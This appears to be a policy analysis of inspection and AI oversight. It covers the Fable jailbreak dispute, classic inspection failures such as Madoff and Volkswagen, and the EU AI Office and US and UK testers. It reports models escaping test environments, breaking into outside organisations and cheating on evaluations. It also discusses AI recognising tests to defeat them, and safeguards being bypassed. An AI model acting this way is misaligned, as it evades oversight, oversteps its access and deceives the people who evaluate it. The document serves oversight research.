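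Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had called officials the night before and told them it had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Before imposing the controls, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which it had released three days earlier.

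The government relented in stages. On June 26 it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, apparently in return for a calmer relationship.

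OpenAI also limited the release of a model, GPT-5.6, at the request of White House offices. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the model launched on June 26 with about 20 partners, each subject to government approval. OpenAI said that this process should not become the long-term default, and it released the model broadly 13 days later.

Officials gave several reasons for the order to Anthropic. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He also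 denied any link to the administration's earlier quarrels with the company.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said that the flaws the jailbreak exposed were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. According to The Free Press Journal, the company later said that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre had found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the government needed to remove Fable from the market.

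The two sides disagreed about which models were similar, the same problem that defeated the defendants in *Armstrong*. GPT-5.5 was comparable in the flaws that the jailbreak exposed, and the government left it alone. But Mythos may have had no equal in the damage it could do without its safeguards, and an official told Axios that other models fell short of the bar it had set. The government had published no standard that would settle which comparison mattered.

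The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, yet restricted foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives an answer, not the model.

Critics had reason to suspect retaliation. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. In March a federal judge paused the measures against the company, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. But in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's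 exclusion of Anthropic's model Claude. The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Neither ruling concerned the export controls.

The restrictions on GPT-5.6 count somewhat against the idea that hostility to Anthropic explains everything. But the government treated OpenAI more gently, making a request before release instead of issuing an order after it. It made that request after people had begun to accuse it of singling out Anthropic, so it may have wanted to look consistent. The public evidence does not show whether the June order was sensible triage, retaliation or some of both.

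Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. An executive order of June 2 had promised a voluntary framework for frontier models and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main objection is that a president could use such a system in secret to delay one company's model and approve a rival's. Outside the left, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the system as licensing in all but name.

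An unexplained penalty may deter companies from displeasing officials rather than from failing safety standards. One person told Axios that companies would now avoid crossing the White House. A developer that does not know which safety standard Anthropic failed cannot make sure that its own model meets it, but it can still try to win officials' favor.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to publish the criteria for choosing targets. A published test of hacking ability, with a threshold, would have helped to settle whether GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos. If there were thousands of deployers to oversee, publishing the criteria would make them easier to game, as it does with risk scores. Frontier developers would expect an inspection every year anyway, so less surprise would be lost. The bigger drawback is reduced flexibility. Developers could train models to score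 just below the threshold, and the criteria might not cover a new kind of danger. The overseer would need an exception for emergencies, which could let favouritism back in. Neutral criteria also don't guarantee equal results, as the tax audits show.

Officials could also record their reasons before each inspection, including who had contacted them about the firm and which similar firms they had passed over. Keeping the record sealed until the inspection was over would preserve the surprise. If each record took an hour, 200 inspections would add about an eighth of one employee's year. Officials could still invent a respectable reason for an inspection, but it would be harder to invent consistent reasons for many, and a record of the firms they spared would supply the comparison that *Armstrong* requires. In the June case, a reviewer could have used such a record to check what Amazon and the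 other callers stood to gain.

Choosing a share of inspections at random does not make them easier to predict, and it makes some favouritism detectable, as it did with the IRS's audits. But it leaves fewer inspections for more suspicious firms, and a small overseer would need years to detect favouritism this way. Suppose 40% of ordinary deployers and 20% of politically connected ones were breaking the rules. By the formula for the size of a trial, an overseer would need about 78 random inspections of each group to detect the difference reliably. If it made a tenth of its 190 deployer inspections a year at random, that would take more than eight years, even if it divided them equally between the groups. Ten frontier developers are too few for such a comparison, although the overseer could still choose the date and subjects of each inspection at random.

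Outside review can be confidential. The IRS showed members of Elzayn's team how it selects audits but limited what they could disclose, so the public learned about the racial gap without learning how to avoid an audit. Reviewing an order before it takes effect would delay it, which could be dangerous if a model really could help someone attack a power grid. An emergency order could instead take effect at once but lapse after, say, 14 days unless a court or an independent panel confirmed it. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to defend its order by June 26, the day the department began to relax it. The Center for American Progress similarly proposes that Congress let the president restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Reviewers would need security clearance to see the evidence and enough expertise to judge a jailbreak, and few people outside the government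 and the AI companies are likely to have both.

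## Inquiries and inspector studies: do inspectors find what is there?

An inspector who visits the right firm may still miss the violation. Inquiries into four well-documented failures, involving an investment fraud, a blood thinner, diesel cars and an airliner, help explain why. Sending more inspectors to do the same work would probably have made little difference in most of these cases.

### Madoff: nobody checked the trades

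In December 2008 Bernard Madoff confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The SEC's inspector general told the Senate that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). Its three examinations and two investigations all missed the fraud. The most detailed complaint listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

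Madoff claimed to trade billions of dollars' worth of shares for clients. Real trades on that scale would have left records with outside bodies such as the Depository Trust Company, which tracks who holds which shares. SEC staff came close to checking such records several times. In 1992 they looked at the depository's records but got them from Madoff. For the 2004 examination they drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulator for trading data, but never sent it because they decided the reply would take too long to review. In 2005 another team wrote to a bank that Madoff claimed to use for clearing trades. The bank said the account had no recent transactions and mentioned a British affiliate that did business with Madoff, but nobody contacted the affiliate.

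For the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), outside experts compared Madoff's paperwork with the depository's records, a check the SEC had not made. They looked at 14 stocks that Madoff had supposedly bought for one client fund. According to his paperwork, the fund held 35.7 million shares of them on January 26, 2005. The depository's records showed 90,200 shares in Madoff's account that day, about one four-hundredth as many. Madoff had expected someone to make this check. He thought it was "game over" after he gave investigators his depository account number in 2006, according to Stabroek News' *Blistering report faults SEC for Madoff misses* (2009).

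A shortage of relevant skills explains the failure better than a shortage of staff. The SEC had enough staff that at one point two teams were conducting almost the same examination, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. Both teams specialised in brokers and had little experience of verifying investment returns, and neither asked for help from colleagues who examined investment advisers. One team concentrated on front-running, or trading ahead of customers' orders. Cooley's *Inspector general concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled* quotes the team supervisor's reason: "that was the area of expertise for my crew". The New York examiners also believed they might face legal liability if they contacted the funds that had invested with Madoff.

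Kotz found no evidence that bribes or personal connections had influenced the examinations, although one SEC official later married Madoff's niece. But the examinations helped Madoff, who cited them to hesitant investors as proof that his business was sound. Clean audits strengthen deterrence in Lukyanov's model, but these drew more victims into the fraud, so they may have done more harm than having no examinations at all.

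### Heparin: the wrong plant and the wrong test

In early 2008 American patients began to have severe allergic reactions to heparin that Baxter made with an active ingredient from a plant in Changzhou, China. The House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008) associates the contaminated drug with at least 81 deaths. According to GAO's *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), the FDA could not establish whether the drug had caused any particular death, partly because many of the patients were already very ill.

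The FDA should have considered inspecting the plant in 2004, when Baxter applied to use it as a supplier. An FDA chemist meant to request an inspection of Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical but picked Changzhou Pharmaceutical from a drop-down menu. The chemist entered the correct reference numbers for the application, but the software did not compare them with the plant's name. The official who handled the request saw that the FDA had inspected Changzhou Pharmaceutical in 2002 and decided no visit was necessary. That plant made a diuretic and an antibiotic, whose production is very different from extracting heparin from pig intestines.

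A simple check in the software might have caught this mistake. More investigators would not have, because the official thought the right plant had already passed. But more money would have helped with routine inspections. PBS News Hour (2008) reported that GAO estimated it would cost more than $67 million to visit foreign drug plants every two years, while the FDA had budgeted about $11 million for 2008.

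But even a thorough visit in 2004 could not have found a contaminant that entered the supply in 2007, though it might have revealed other faults serious enough for the FDA to reject the supplier. Someone had apparently diluted the raw heparin with a modified dietary supplement that cost about $20 a kilogram to make, compared with $2,000 for raw heparin. Standard laboratory tests did not detect the difference. The adulteration probably happened before the material reached the Changzhou plant, among suppliers that the FDA did not normally visit. Two of these suppliers refused investigators full access even after the crisis began, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *No inspections of heparin sites in China in 20 months pre-crisis* (2010). The FDA needed a better chemical test, which it had by March 2008 with help from outside scientists.

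Baxter's own checks did no better. It began buying from the plant in 2004 but relied on another company's assessment until it did its own audit in 2007, according to Pew's *Heparin*. Baxter's auditors visited in September 2007 and were satisfied that the plant had dealt with the problems they found. Five months later, FDA investigators found faults so serious that the agency blocked the plant's exports. The House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations concluded that either the auditors were less than competent or the plant had deteriorated very quickly. The FDA's team may also have looked harder because it knew that patients had died. If so, the difference between the two visits' findings overstates how much better FDA investigators are at routine inspections.

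### Volkswagen: a test that the cars could recognise

From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. The software kept emissions of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful gases, below the legal limit during the test but let them rise on the road. About half a million cars had such "defeat devices", according to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group.

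The council paid for the study that exposed them to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, not to look for fraud, according to slides by the university test team, CAFEE (2019). For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on Californian roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. Both were well below the limit in the official laboratory test. The report did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both cars as Volkswagens.

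The EPA itself tested only a few dozen cars a year, but testing thousands with the same laboratory procedure would not have exposed Volkswagen's software. A small team found far more by using a different test. An AI system that can tell when an overseer is testing it could defeat a standard test in the same way, whether or not its developer intended this.

Road tests could also mislead. One of the Volkswagens stayed below the limit on flat highway with the cruise control on, so a team that had tested it only under those conditions might have cleared it. The third car, from another manufacturer, generally met the limit but reached about ten times the limit on hilly rural roads. High readings therefore justified further investigation but did not prove cheating.

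The university team submitted its report in May 2014, and Volkswagen engineers did not admit to the defeat device until September 2015. In between, the company offered a voluntary recall. According to the EPA's notice of violation, it admitted this only when regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. The researchers had found the discrepancy but had no power to make the company explain it.

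### The 737 MAX: delegated checks

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft without recognising how dangerous the software could be. During development, Boeing had greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tail, and some of the FAA staff assessing the aircraft did not know this.

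American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. The Boeing employees who checked the company's designs for the FAA therefore depended on Boeing for their pay and careers, a conflict of interest much like that of Gujarat's auditors. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had called the outcome catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but none reported it to the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of such employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

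More FAA staff might have helped here, since the agency had only a few dozen people to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated authority. With more engineers, it could have kept more of the MCAS work in-house. But if those engineers had read only an out-of-date description of the software, they would still have assessed the wrong system. The FAA also needed specialists in how pilots react to several alarms at once, and a firm rule that Boeing must report changes to safety-critical systems. In December 2020, Congress tightened the disclosure rules and gave the FAA more control over which employees can act for it.

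A manufacturer's engineers usually know its aircraft better than any official does. If the FAA had ended delegation altogether, it would have had to recruit many of them or certify aircraft much more slowly. An AI overseer that relied on a developer's own staff to test the developer's models would gain the same kind of expertise, but those staff might also fail to tell the overseer about problems.

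### What inquiries leave out

Inquiries are held after failures, so none of the four cases shows what share of violations inspectors normally find. An agency that finds 95% of 1,000 serious violations misses 50, as does one that finds half of 100, and inquiries into the two sets of misses could look much the same. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades, during which flying became much safer, but successful certifications do not prompt inquiries.

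It is also hard to tell what caused failures by studying failures alone. The SEC's inspector general blamed inexperienced teams and poor planning, among other things. Some equally inexperienced teams may have found other frauds, and without comparing the two groups nobody can say how much experience mattered. Hindsight also makes it easy to see which of many complaints deserved attention. This is less of a problem when criticizing the failure to check Madoff's trades, because the check was easy enough to make whenever someone alleged that trades were fictitious.

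The cases that lead to inquiries are also unusual. In three of these four, someone deliberately deceived the inspectors. An employer who has neglected to put a guard on a machine is much easier to catch, so detection rates for ordinary violations are probably higher than these cases suggest. An agency could measure these rates by backchecking a sample of inspections, or by planting known faults and counting how many its inspectors find.

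### Investigators who return to the same plant

Studies of many ordinary inspections avoid the selection problem. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) tested whether FDA inspection results predicted later recalls of medical devices, using 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006. Recalls were a better measure for this purpose than violations found, because a fall in violations could mean either a better plant or a less careful investigator. Ball argued that recalls are also hard to manipulate (Cutting Tool Engineering, *UI study*), although a company has some control over when it announces one.

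The FDA inspections did predict recalls, so investigators were finding at least some real signs of poor quality. But the results were an unreliable guide to recall risk when the investigator had been to the plant before. Whatever the inspection found, recall risk was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. Siemsen suggested that managers get to know the investigator and relax their standards, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). The investigator may also look less carefully, which would explain why the results predicted less.

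The 57% is the less certain of the two figures. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits. The FDA also did not assign investigators at random. If it tended to send the same person back to plants it considered risky, those plants might have had more recalls no matter who inspected them.

INFORMS reports that rotating investigators would prevent an estimated 100 recalls a year, or 20% of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel. The recall figure seems high, because only about a third of the inspections were repeat visits, and most of those were second visits. If all plants were otherwise equally prone to recalls, removing the extra risk from repeat visits would reduce recalls by only about 8%, or roughly 40 a year. The estimate could still be right if repeat visits were concentrated at plants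 with many recalls. Even at 40 a year, the travel would cost only about $20,000 for each recall prevented.

### Tired inspectors

Inspectors' schedules also affect how many violations they record. In a draft called *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) studied 12,017 food safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, one Illinois county and one New Jersey county. They compared separate visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so the results could not be explained by some inspectors being stricter or some kitchens being dirtier than others.

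Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, and 5.07% fewer when a visit threatened to run past the time they usually finished work. Together these effects would reduce citations on the fourth visit of a long day by about 14%, compared with a first visit that was not at risk of running late. The researchers allowed for the time of day, and inspectors told them that hygiene often gets worse as more customers arrive, so the drop is unlikely to reflect kitchens getting cleaner during the day. Inspectors did not save the easy places for last either, since establishments visited later in the day had, if anything, slightly worse records.

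Inspectors were also influenced by the last place they had inspected. Each extra violation there raised the number they cited at the next establishment by about 1.5%. After interviewing inspectors, the researchers assumed that inspectors overlook violations but do not invent them. If that is right, seeing a bad kitchen makes inspectors more alert at the next one, but if they do sometimes invent violations, it may instead make them unfair to the next owner.

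The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020), estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if managers removed the effects of the daily schedule and doubled the effect of the previous visit. Doubling that effect would be hard, since managers cannot schedule a restaurant with many violations before every inspection. Removing fatigue alone would probably gain much less, because inspectors in the draft's sample averaged fewer than two inspections a day. Limiting late visits would still be worthwhile because it costs almost nothing. These figures compare tired inspectors with fresh ones, who also miss violations, so they do not show what share of all violations inspectors detect.

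### Raising the detection rate

Independent data is the remedy with the best evidence behind it. It would have exposed Madoff and did expose Volkswagen, and the backchecks in Gujarat revealed false reports at hundreds of ordinary plants, which were not chosen because inspection had failed there. The SEC Office of Inspector General recommended requiring examiners to verify a sample of transactions with a third party. The data must reach the inspector without passing through the firm, unlike the depository records of 1992, which came through Madoff's firm. A body overseeing AI could, for example, ask the owner of a data centre how much computing power a developer had used, but this would not be an independent check if the developer owned the data centre.

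Experience and rotation conflict only if an inspector's experience comes from one firm. The Madoff teams needed people who had examined many investment advisers, whereas the device investigators seem to have become less effective as they grew familiar with a particular plant. An agency can therefore keep experienced staff and still rotate them, though this is harder when many investigators are too new to work alone, as at the FDA today. Ball's team also tested a milder rule forbidding an agency to send the same investigator to a plant twice in a row. About 73% of repeat visits in the sample would have broken it. An overseer of ten AI developers could follow the rule with only two teams, but each team would have to relearn a developer's systems every time it returned.

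Inspectors who arrive unexpectedly may also see more of what a firm normally does. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025), a working paper on health care, estimates that making inspection dates unpredictable could induce as much extra effort as inspecting 12% more often. The estimate comes from a model, but it suggests a way to get more out of the same number of inspectors. Surprise would not have helped against Volkswagen's software, which could recognise a test whenever it took place.

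All of these remedies depend on inspectors having the authority to follow a lead. The SEC already had the power to demand Madoff's trading records, but its examiners feared trouble if they contacted clients, so the inspector general asked managers to state clearly that they would support staff who pursued evidence. At the FAA, according to the House committee, managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. Hiring more inspectors would not have solved that problem at either agency. The FDA faced a different obstacle when heparin suppliers refused to admit its inspectors, because it had limited power in China. It could still keep their product out of the United States, much as American regulators could refuse to approve Volkswagen's next models.

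## The record so far of bodies that oversee AI

Most government testers, including the American and British testing centres, can examine an AI company's models only with its consent. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, which gained the power to demand access only on August 2, 2026. California and New York State rely mostly on what developers publish and report, and New York City waits for complaints about hiring software. Only New York City's system has been running long enough for outsiders to count how many firms seem to comply.

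### The AI Office's powers

The EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In May 2026, Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without yet discussing access. Since the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, neither company can lawfully refuse it access.

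Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that escalate in sequence, with fines behind them:

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Demand technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on models | More than 30 companies have received one |
| Evaluations | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it, with access to source code if necessary | None |
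| Measures | Require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The European Commission can evaluate a model when documents are not enough to judge it, or when the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, warns of a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm). Before it demands access or corrective measures, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since August 10, sets out how providers must give access to a model and how they can respond to preliminary findings before a fine.

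Christoph puts the maximum fine for ignoring an information request or refusing access at 1% of turnover. This seems to be a mistake. Article 101 of the Act sets a 3% ceiling for those offences, the same as for breaking the substantive rules, and the 1% figure comes from a different article, on misleading national authorities. The difference matters because a developer with damaging test results would have a good reason to withhold them if the maximum fine for doing so were a third of the maximum for the violation.

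The powers have gaps. Providers of models that went on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. Most deployers do not yet face the Act's main obligations either, so the EU's experience so far is almost entirely with developers. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring and lending, to December 2, 2027. National authorities will enforce most of those rules, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* notes that enforcement will depend on governments giving them adequate resources.

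### Staff and first requests

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A few days before the new powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure, 36, for the unit that evaluates models. On July 31 the Commission announced that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

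This is generous by the standards of other inspectorates, at least per firm. Forty people for ten frontier developers would be four per developer, whereas the FDA has one investigator for about every 22 drug plants. But the AI Office also supervises many smaller providers, and the Omnibus made it responsible for AI systems built on their provider's own model and for those inside the largest online platforms. Frontier models also change much faster than drug plants.

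The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients across the United States, Europe and Asia.

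According to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain to the Commission how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, said the Commission did not ask others because the AI Office had already been in close dialogue with them. The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

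The copyright requests followed a sensible rule, since companies drew formal attention by failing to do something anyone could check. The choice of targets for the safety questions is harder to judge. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. According to Christoph, providers that signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, can also expect more trust and fewer requests. This approach saves staff time and rewards cooperation, but it could also favour companies that are good at talking to regulators, which may not be the safest ones.

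An information request resembles the Norwegian importers' self-audits, which missed many violators. The AI Office's requests have more force because misleading answers can bring a fine, but someone still has to discover that the answers are misleading. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter on a similar problem from three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The groups point out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them, for example on computing power and test results.

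The Office does have sources of information that developers do not control. By the time its new powers took effect, it had opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, a complaints tool, and a separate channel for companies that build products on others' models. An engineer could report that a safety test never took place, which the developer would be unlikely to volunteer. The Commission has not published how many reports the Office has received.

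### Two intrusions and the limits of the Act

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed intrusions by their models that no inspection had uncovered. OpenAI said its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan reports that they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and were trying to cheat on their own evaluation. On July 31 Anthropic said its models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during tests.

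Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on October 9 that the requests to advanced developers covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to the European Commission, the panel was holding a special meeting that day on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

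In November, the Commission sent the two companies a second round of questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Both companies replied, and the second set of answers arrived on November 24, according to the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). The Commission declined to say how many incidents the companies had reported.

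Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, said that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the Act at the testing stage, but that the Act can apply once a model has escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

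The text of the Act partly supports both sides. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Such an exclusion normally limits everything else in a law, which favours Scannell. But Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If the exclusion covered all development before release, the word "development" in Article 55 would seem to apply only to further work on models already released.

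That exception could matter because Stan names OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, as one of the two that escaped. If Sol was already on sale in the EU at the time, the exclusion may not protect OpenAI for that model, even if it does for the other. Another difficulty is that OpenAI's intrusion happened before the Commission could enforce these rules. The obligations already applied to newer models in July, but nobody has tested whether the Commission can fine a company for what it did then.

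If testing is outside the Act, the Commission cannot use it to oversee that stage, however many staff it hires, and a developer could keep a dangerous model in testing for months without breaking the Act's rules. The Commission could still ask how the developer secures its released models, but that would be an indirect way to deal with a model that escaped before release.

According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Commission says that it has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies. The article also reports, citing people who spoke to Bloomberg, that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. The same people said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment.

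### What four months without a fine can show

Developers can infer very little from the absence of a fine so far. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the rules taking effect in 2023, but it did not fine the company until December 2025. If an AI Act case opened this month and took as long, the fine would come in late 2028. Developers would probably have replaced the models involved several times by then.

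The method Lukyanov applied to missed audits can give a rough estimate of how much a developer learns when the AI Office fines no one. Suppose the developer thinks the Office is equally likely to be tough or lenient. A tough office would have a 2% chance of fining someone in its first four months, and a lenient one no chance. After four months without a fine, the developer should raise its estimate that the Office is lenient from 50% to only 50.5%. The Office can start an evaluation sooner than it can impose a fine. If a tough office had a 40% chance of opening one by now and a lenient one 10%, the absence of any evaluation should raise the estimate from 50% to 60%. These probabilities are invented, but they suggest that developers can learn more from whether the Office starts testing models than from whether it fines anyone, at least until about 2028.

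The office sent more than 30 requests in its first month, which is some evidence that it is not lenient. Christoph argues that the early Digital Services Act cases led platforms to take the law more seriously well before any fine. This is plausible, but Christoph does not measure the effect.

It will also be hard to tell how much the AI Office has changed developers' behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons to tighten security after their models broke into other organisations, so any improvement since July could have happened without the Commission. The copyright requests offer a better test, because anyone can count how many of the companies that had not published a summary of their training data publish one after a request. But the law took full effect in the same month as the requests, so without similar companies that got no request, the count would not show how much of the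 change was due to the requests.

The biggest gap in the record is the detection rate. The Commission could easily question every frontier developer once a year, so deterrence would depend on the detection and sanction rates. It has published nothing that would let an outsider estimate either rate.

### The American and British testers

The US government's AI testing centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department and tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. It cannot require access or fine anyone.

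CAISSI is small and has lacked steady leadership. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. At $250,000 per employee, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since been acting director.

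Congress has considered giving the centre more money. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

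The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Publication was one of its few ways to put pressure on developers. OSHA's press releases suggest that publicity can work, though they named employers who had already received large fines. A developer that does badly in a secret test need only worry about the government's private reaction. Secrecy can also hide good results. The public heard that the centre's researchers thought highly of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable only because Anthropic said so.

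The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre influence and money.

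The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June showed that the government can act against a developer even though CAISI cannot. If the White House acts on more of CAISI's findings, the sanction rate will rise, but developers would have less reason to think that a good safety result protects them. That could weaken deterrence, which depends on compliant firms being treated better than violators. In September President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will check compliance.

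The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has no more legal power than CAISI but far more people. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It tests models that developers choose to share. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had tested more than 30 advanced systems and found ways around the safeguards of every one.

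The same report gives some evidence that safeguards are improving. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way round one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The institute's testing may have contributed, since developers can fix the weaknesses it finds before release. But developers also had commercial and legal reasons to strengthen these protections, and two models are weak evidence of a trend.

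These results suggest that the institute is good at detection when it gets access. It is less clear whether it deters developers, because they can ignore its findings without breaking any law. They can also stop sharing models with the institute if it embarrasses them, which gives it a reason to be tactful in public. Gujarat's auditors had a similar reason to please the plants that hired them, although the institute does not depend on developers for its income.

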